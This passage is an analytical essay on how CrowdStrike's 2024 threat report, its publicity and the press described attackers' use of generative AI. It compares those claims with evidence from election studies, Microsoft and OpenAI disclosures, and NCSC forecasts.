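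Carr and Köhler (2024), in *AI-pocalypse Now?*, published by the Munich Security Conference, found more prolific use of AI in Pakistan, Indonesia and India, where it was used to produce audio and video messages from candidates. These messages are not necessarily deceptive. Britain had clearer cases of the domestic disinformation CrowdStrike expected. Stockwell, in *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute*, submitted to the British parliament in January 2025, described users who made deepfakes of politicians and ran fake bot accounts to promote their own party.

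### Did AI content reach people or change votes?

CrowdStrike forecast only that adversaries would use AI, which they did. Most of the evidence from 2024 suggests that the AI-generated content did not reach many people.

By October 2024, OpenAI had disrupted four networks that used its models for at least some election content. None attracted viral engagement or built a lasting audience. OpenAI rated all four at two on a six-point scale for the impact of such operations. The deceptive activity that got the most attention in its report was a hoax about AI that was not made with AI.

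Meta's figures are similar. Clegg, then its president of global affairs, wrote that AI content on elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1% of all fact-checked misinformation during the year's major elections, and that covert networks had gained only slightly in productivity from AI. But fact-checkers examine a small part of what people post, and they may not recognise a good fake. Meta also noted that some operations had moved to platforms with fewer safeguards, where its figures would miss them. For example, fake videos about the American election that US intelligence linked to Russia appeared on X and Telegram. OpenAI likewise sees only what people do with its own models, and both companies had a commercial interest in finding little harm.

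Researchers outside the companies also found few cases. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, looked for viral AI disinformation and deepfakes around the British, French and European Parliament elections. It found 16 confirmed cases, according to IET's *Researchers find no evidence that AI-generated content impacted recent European elections* (2024). The institute's later study described the volume in the United States as "far higher – albeit still relatively moderate", as quoted in the law firm Gilbert + Tobin's *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections*.

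The reach was limited partly because making content was never the hardest part of an information operation. ODNI said that for AI to become a serious risk, foreign actors needed to get around the restrictions in commercial tools without being caught, have sophisticated models of their own, and target and spread the results. An official told reporters that they were behind in all three, according to The Washington Times (2024). Older methods that didn't need AI also still worked. Russian actors staged a video in which a performer falsely claimed that Harris had injured her in a hit-and-run accident.

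American intelligence officials saw AI as an aid to existing influence operations. Connecticut Public (2024) quoted an official who called it "a malign influence accelerant, not yet a revolutionary influence tool".

It is much harder to establish whether any of this changed votes. Likes and shares show that people saw something, but not that it changed their minds. None of these reviews compared voters who saw the content with similar voters who did not, which would be a good test. Stockwell reported "no conclusive evidence" that AI disinformation had meaningfully affected any result in 2024. He gave two reasons to think the effect was small. There was little AI disinformation compared with false statements by politicians and influencers, and the people who consumed deepfakes often agreed with them already. These are good reasons to doubt that AI decided a national election, but they cannot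 rule out an effect in a close local race, where there are fewer fact-checkers.

CrowdStrike's later account of 2024 was less cautious. The foreword to its 2025 report says generative AI "played a pivotal role" in sophisticated campaigns that year, and includes operations to disrupt elections among its examples. The analysts' section shows that adversaries used AI to produce content at scale, but does not measure its effect on voters. CrowdStrike also argued that an information operation may achieve its aim even if the target knows the content is fake, a possibility that counts of views and votes do not rule out.

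Stockwell found some of this indirect harm. Some users no longer knew whether the election material they saw was real, and female politicians in Britain were distressed by pornographic deepfakes of themselves. Warnings about AI could also cause harm. During the British election, people accused a real candidate of being AI-generated because his profile picture looked edited, and he received online abuse as a result.

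## How the press and the security community received it

CrowdStrike's most cautious finding about AI, that its analysts had rarely seen attackers use it in break-ins, barely appeared in the news. The company left it out of its own publicity, and most reporters then left it out too, although several of them had read at least parts of the full report.

### The company's own wording

CrowdStrike promoted the report with a press release and a web page, and condensed it in its *2024 Global Threat Report Executive Summary* (2024). The claim about AI changed across these versions.

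| Document | What CrowdStrike wrote about AI | Includes "rarely observed"? |
|---|---|---|
| Full report | It can "potentially lower the entry barrier" for less sophisticated attackers | Yes |
| Executive summary | Almost the same sentence, with "potentially" | No |
| Press release | States and hacktivists were experimenting with it to "lower the barrier of entry" | No |
| Web page | It helps groups like SCATTERED SPIDER "break in faster" | No |

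The report's layout also gives more prominence to the bolder claim. CrowdStrike repeated the lines about "democratized" computing and the entry barrier as a pull quote in capitals, while the sentence saying that AI was rarely observed is on the same page in ordinary type.

In the press release, CrowdStrike dropped the word "potentially" and described lowering the barrier to carrying out attacks as something attackers wanted. That would be an odd aim for a state hacking group, which gains little from making attacks easier for amateurs. Most likely, someone rewrote the analysts' view of what AI might do as an observation of what attackers were trying to do.

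The release's claim about sophisticated attacks also names the wrong groups. It mentions "nation-state actors and hacktivists," which fits the two propaganda cases from 2023, but omits criminals, who carried out both break-ins.

On its web page, CrowdStrike said that phishing, social engineering and bought passwords let SCATTERED SPIDER get in faster "with the help of generative AI". The script described in the report does not support this claim, because the group was already inside its victim's systems when it ran the script.

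The page also says that trends from 2023 "already prove AI was often used for social engineering". The report describes no such case from 2023, and the malware emails that CrowdStrike counted among its earliest confirmed cases date from March 2024. The page is undated and gives a higher count of adversaries than the report, so the company may have written it some months later, but newer evidence would support the claim only if it concerned 2023.

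CrowdStrike also held an online briefing, CrowdStrike's *Under the Radar*, and advertised it with the topic "How generative AI is helping adversaries level up".

### What reporters added and left out

On the morning of the release, The Independent ran a story from the British news agency PA, *Generative AI and elections are key focus for hackers in 2024* (Landi, 2024). Landi wrote that, according to the report, AI "was helping" to "lower the entry barrier" for less skilled hackers. The story left out the word "potentially", which comes just before the quoted phrase in the report, and so presented a possibility as something already happening. Elsewhere Landi was more careful, writing that criminals were "likely" to exploit such tools and "could" use them to write code.

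Landi did not mention that AI use was rare. The story quotes a passage about content moderation that is in the full report but not in the release or the summary, so PA evidently had more than the publicity material. Landi also printed all of Adam Meyers's prepared statement, including the advice that organisations "must embrace a platform-approach", which is how CrowdStrike sells its software. The Press and Journal (2024), a Scottish newspaper, carried the same story, so its version is not an independent account.

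Meyers told TIME that AI could be a "huge factor" in the year's elections and that its use was "going to get worse" (Bergengruen, 2024, *Hackers Could Use ChatGPT to Target 2024 Elections*). The article says that CrowdStrike's analysts had detected AI through comments in attackers' scripts. That evidence came from the break-in at a financial company and had nothing to do with elections.

Bergengruen wrote that, according to the report, hackers linked to Russia, China, North Korea and Iran were testing AI. The report's AI pages describe use by only China among those countries, though they mention alleged research interest in deepfakes by Russia and Iran. Microsoft and OpenAI had named the same four countries in a disclosure the week before. The TIME article omits CrowdStrike's finding that use was rare, but it includes a similar caution from Microsoft, which said it had seen no "significant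 attacks" using the models it monitored.

MeriTalk (2024), which covers US government technology, reported an "unprecedented surge" in foreign adversaries using stolen credentials, exploiting cloud systems and "employing AI technology for malicious purposes". In CrowdStrike's press release, "surge" refers to stolen credentials, and "unprecedented" comes from Meyers's description of stealthy operations. MeriTalk joined the two words and applied the phrase to AI as well, which neither the release nor the report supports. It also gave the press release's headline as the report's title.

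Some of the technology press made similar changes to the report's claims. VentureBeat's *The five most alarming cyber threats from CrowdStrike's 2024 Global Threat Report* (2024) has a paragraph on state attackers "accelerating" their use of generative AI, but its main example is SCATTERED SPIDER, a criminal group. It describes the group's use of one script at one company as attacks launched with AI against "North American financial entities". SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike warns of surge in adversaries using stolen credentials* (2024) repeats the release's sentence about states and hacktivists almost word for word, and presents who is using generative AI as the interesting part.

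CRN, a magazine for companies that sell technology, reported the finding in *5 Big Things To Know From CrowdStrike's 2024 Threat Report* (2024). Under the heading "GenAI Myths Vs. Reality", the article quotes the "rarely observed" sentence and concludes that there was little evidence of AI helping attackers in 2023. Meyers told the magazine that CrowdStrike had occasionally seen attackers experiment with AI, but "not in malware code writing or exploit development". He described them using it for simple scripts, such as one for extracting a list of users from a Microsoft cloud account.

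Meyers was more worried about Sora, a text-to-video tool that OpenAI had announced but not yet released. He told CRN that if it worked reliably, it would "democratize the ability to do high-quality disinformation campaigns". Bergengruen quoted the same words in TIME but connected them to state-linked hackers improving their use of AI in general. Meyers may have made the remark twice, but in CRN he was making a conditional forecast about one unreleased product.

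CRN, VentureBeat and SiliconANGLE all gave the average breakout time for 2022 as 79 minutes, but the figure in the report and the release is 84. The shared error suggests that the three outlets used the same source, perhaps an early version of CrowdStrike's material.

### Why the warning was easy to believe

On 14 February 2024, a week before the report came out, Microsoft and OpenAI disclosed that five state-linked hacking groups had used OpenAI's models (Microsoft, *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI*, 2024; OpenAI, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors*, 2024). Microsoft found the activity by watching infrastructure it had already linked to the groups, and OpenAI closed the groups' accounts.

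The Russian group, which overlaps with the one CrowdStrike calls FANCY BEAR, asked about satellite communications and radar imaging. A North Korean group looked for experts on North Korea's weapons and drafted text probably meant for phishing. An Iranian group wrote phishing emails, including one intended to lure prominent feminists to a website, and tried to get code for evading detection. One of the two Chinese groups used the models for scripts and translation. The other used them much like a search engine, and the model refused when it asked for help with potentially malicious code.

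Microsoft and OpenAI had better evidence of AI use than CrowdStrike had from its second break-in, because they could describe what people had asked the models to do. Microsoft described only "early-stage, incremental moves" and had seen no particularly novel techniques. OpenAI cited earlier tests in which GPT-4 offered attackers only "limited, incremental capabilities" beyond what they could already do with public, non-AI tools.

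Landi wrote incorrectly that OpenAI had "confirmed" that AI was helping less capable hackers. All five groups in OpenAI's disclosure were established state-linked operations, and one belonged to Russian military intelligence. The disclosure supported the press release's statement that states were experimenting with AI, although CrowdStrike had not published those cases itself. It covered only OpenAI's models, so it could not show how common such use was.

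Some coverage of the disclosure also went beyond what the companies had found. ITPro ran the headline *Microsoft and OpenAI warn state-backed threat actors are using generative AI en masse to wage cyber attacks*. OpenAI's view had changed little by October 2025, when Michael Flossman, who led its threat intelligence engineering, told reporters that the cases it disrupted showed "incremental efficiency gains, not new capabilities", according to Scripps News.

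Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's advisory body on computer security, supported the claim about less skilled attackers more directly. In *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, published on 24 January 2024, the NCSC judged that AI "lowers the barrier" for novice criminals, hackers-for-hire and hacktivists, without the qualifier "potentially". But it limited this judgement to gaining access and gathering information. It separately estimated how much AI would add to each kind of activity over two years, on a scale of minimal, moderate, "uplift" and significant.

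| Activity | Novices | Organised criminals and capable states | Most capable states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researching targets | Uplift | Moderate | Moderate |
| Social engineering and passwords | Significant, from a low base | Uplift | Uplift |
| Malware and other tools | Moderate, from a low base | Minimal | Realistic possibility of uplift |
| Moving through a network | None | Minimal | Minimal |
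| Taking data out | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

According to NCSC's table, AI would help novices most with fooling people and not at all with moving from one machine to another. A larger gain for novices does not make them as capable as experts, because they start from a much lower level. The table is more useful than CrowdStrike's general statement about a lower barrier to entry, because it distinguishes between types of attack and attacker, and NCSC defined its terms of probability.

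NCSC drew on classified intelligence as well as public sources and published no cases, so outsiders could not check its judgements. In its coverage, TechTarget noted a contrary finding on phishing from Splunk, a maker of security and data software, that AI tools did not make targeted emails more effective. In a follow-up covering the period to 2027, NCSC still expected access to widen, judging it "highly likely" that the spread of AI-enabled tools would give more groups the means to break into systems.

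Reporters had recently heard similar warnings from Microsoft, OpenAI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) when CrowdStrike's report came out. Microsoft and OpenAI had documented skilled groups getting modest help from AI, while the NCSC had mostly forecast what novices would gain. None of this corroborated the two break-ins CrowdStrike described.

### Comment from researchers

Independent comment on the report's AI pages is scarce. CrowdStrike's *Cybersecurity and Election Security Resource Center* lists coverage by TIME, The Independent, MeriTalk and Nextgov, alongside television and newsletter appearances by company executives. Trade sites also republished CrowdStrike's press release, but that shows only that it circulated. CRN's article is the most sceptical, but its doubts came from the report itself and from CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers.

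*From Promise to Peril* (2025), a study of language models in attack and defence, argues that LLMs may let low-skilled hackers operate with a sophistication once reserved for advanced groups. It cites CrowdStrike's report as highlighting this trend, with SCATTERED SPIDER's script as the example. The paper describes the case accurately, keeping CrowdStrike's "likely", but the group is a poor example of beginners catching up because CrowdStrike called its methods in the cloud "progressive and sophisticated".

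People concerned with the risks of AI took notice of the OpenAI disclosure. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, called it "very tangible evidence" of kinds of misuse that AI safety researchers had warned about. That is a fair reading, since the disclosure named groups and described their requests, but the disclosure does not support CrowdStrike's claim about novices.

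### CrowdStrike's commercial interest

CrowdStrike sells protection against the attacks it describes, which gives it a reason to make them sound alarming. On the day of the report, it announced three new products in the same blog post that summarised the findings. One included an "AI-powered" system for examining suspicious files. In the foreword, George Kurtz wrote that AI could help low-skilled attackers, claimed that "good enough" security no longer sufficed, and then turned to the Falcon platform and its built-in generative AI. According to the introduction, CrowdStrike's new products are one of the greatest reasons attackers are becoming stealthier.

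CrowdStrike's statements about AI are more believable because they weakened the case for buying its products. Its analysts reported that attackers rarely used AI and that criminals' own models were often scams. Meyers then told CRN that attackers were not using AI to write malware.

The objection is much stronger against the publicity, where CrowdStrike removed the caveats and each change made the threat sound larger or more certain. CrowdStrike (2025) did the same in a blog post, which said that lower-skilled adversaries "are abusing AI" for tasks that once needed advanced expertise and dropped the "potentially" used the year before.

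Microsoft and OpenAI also had commercial interests. Microsoft promoted its own AI security product in its disclosure, and OpenAI had good reason to show that its models gave attackers little help. CrowdStrike, by contrast, stood to gain from alarm, yet it and OpenAI both found only limited use of AI in attacks up to early 2024. Most reporters left this finding out, but the agreement between companies with opposing incentives makes it one of the better-supported statements in the report's pages on AI.
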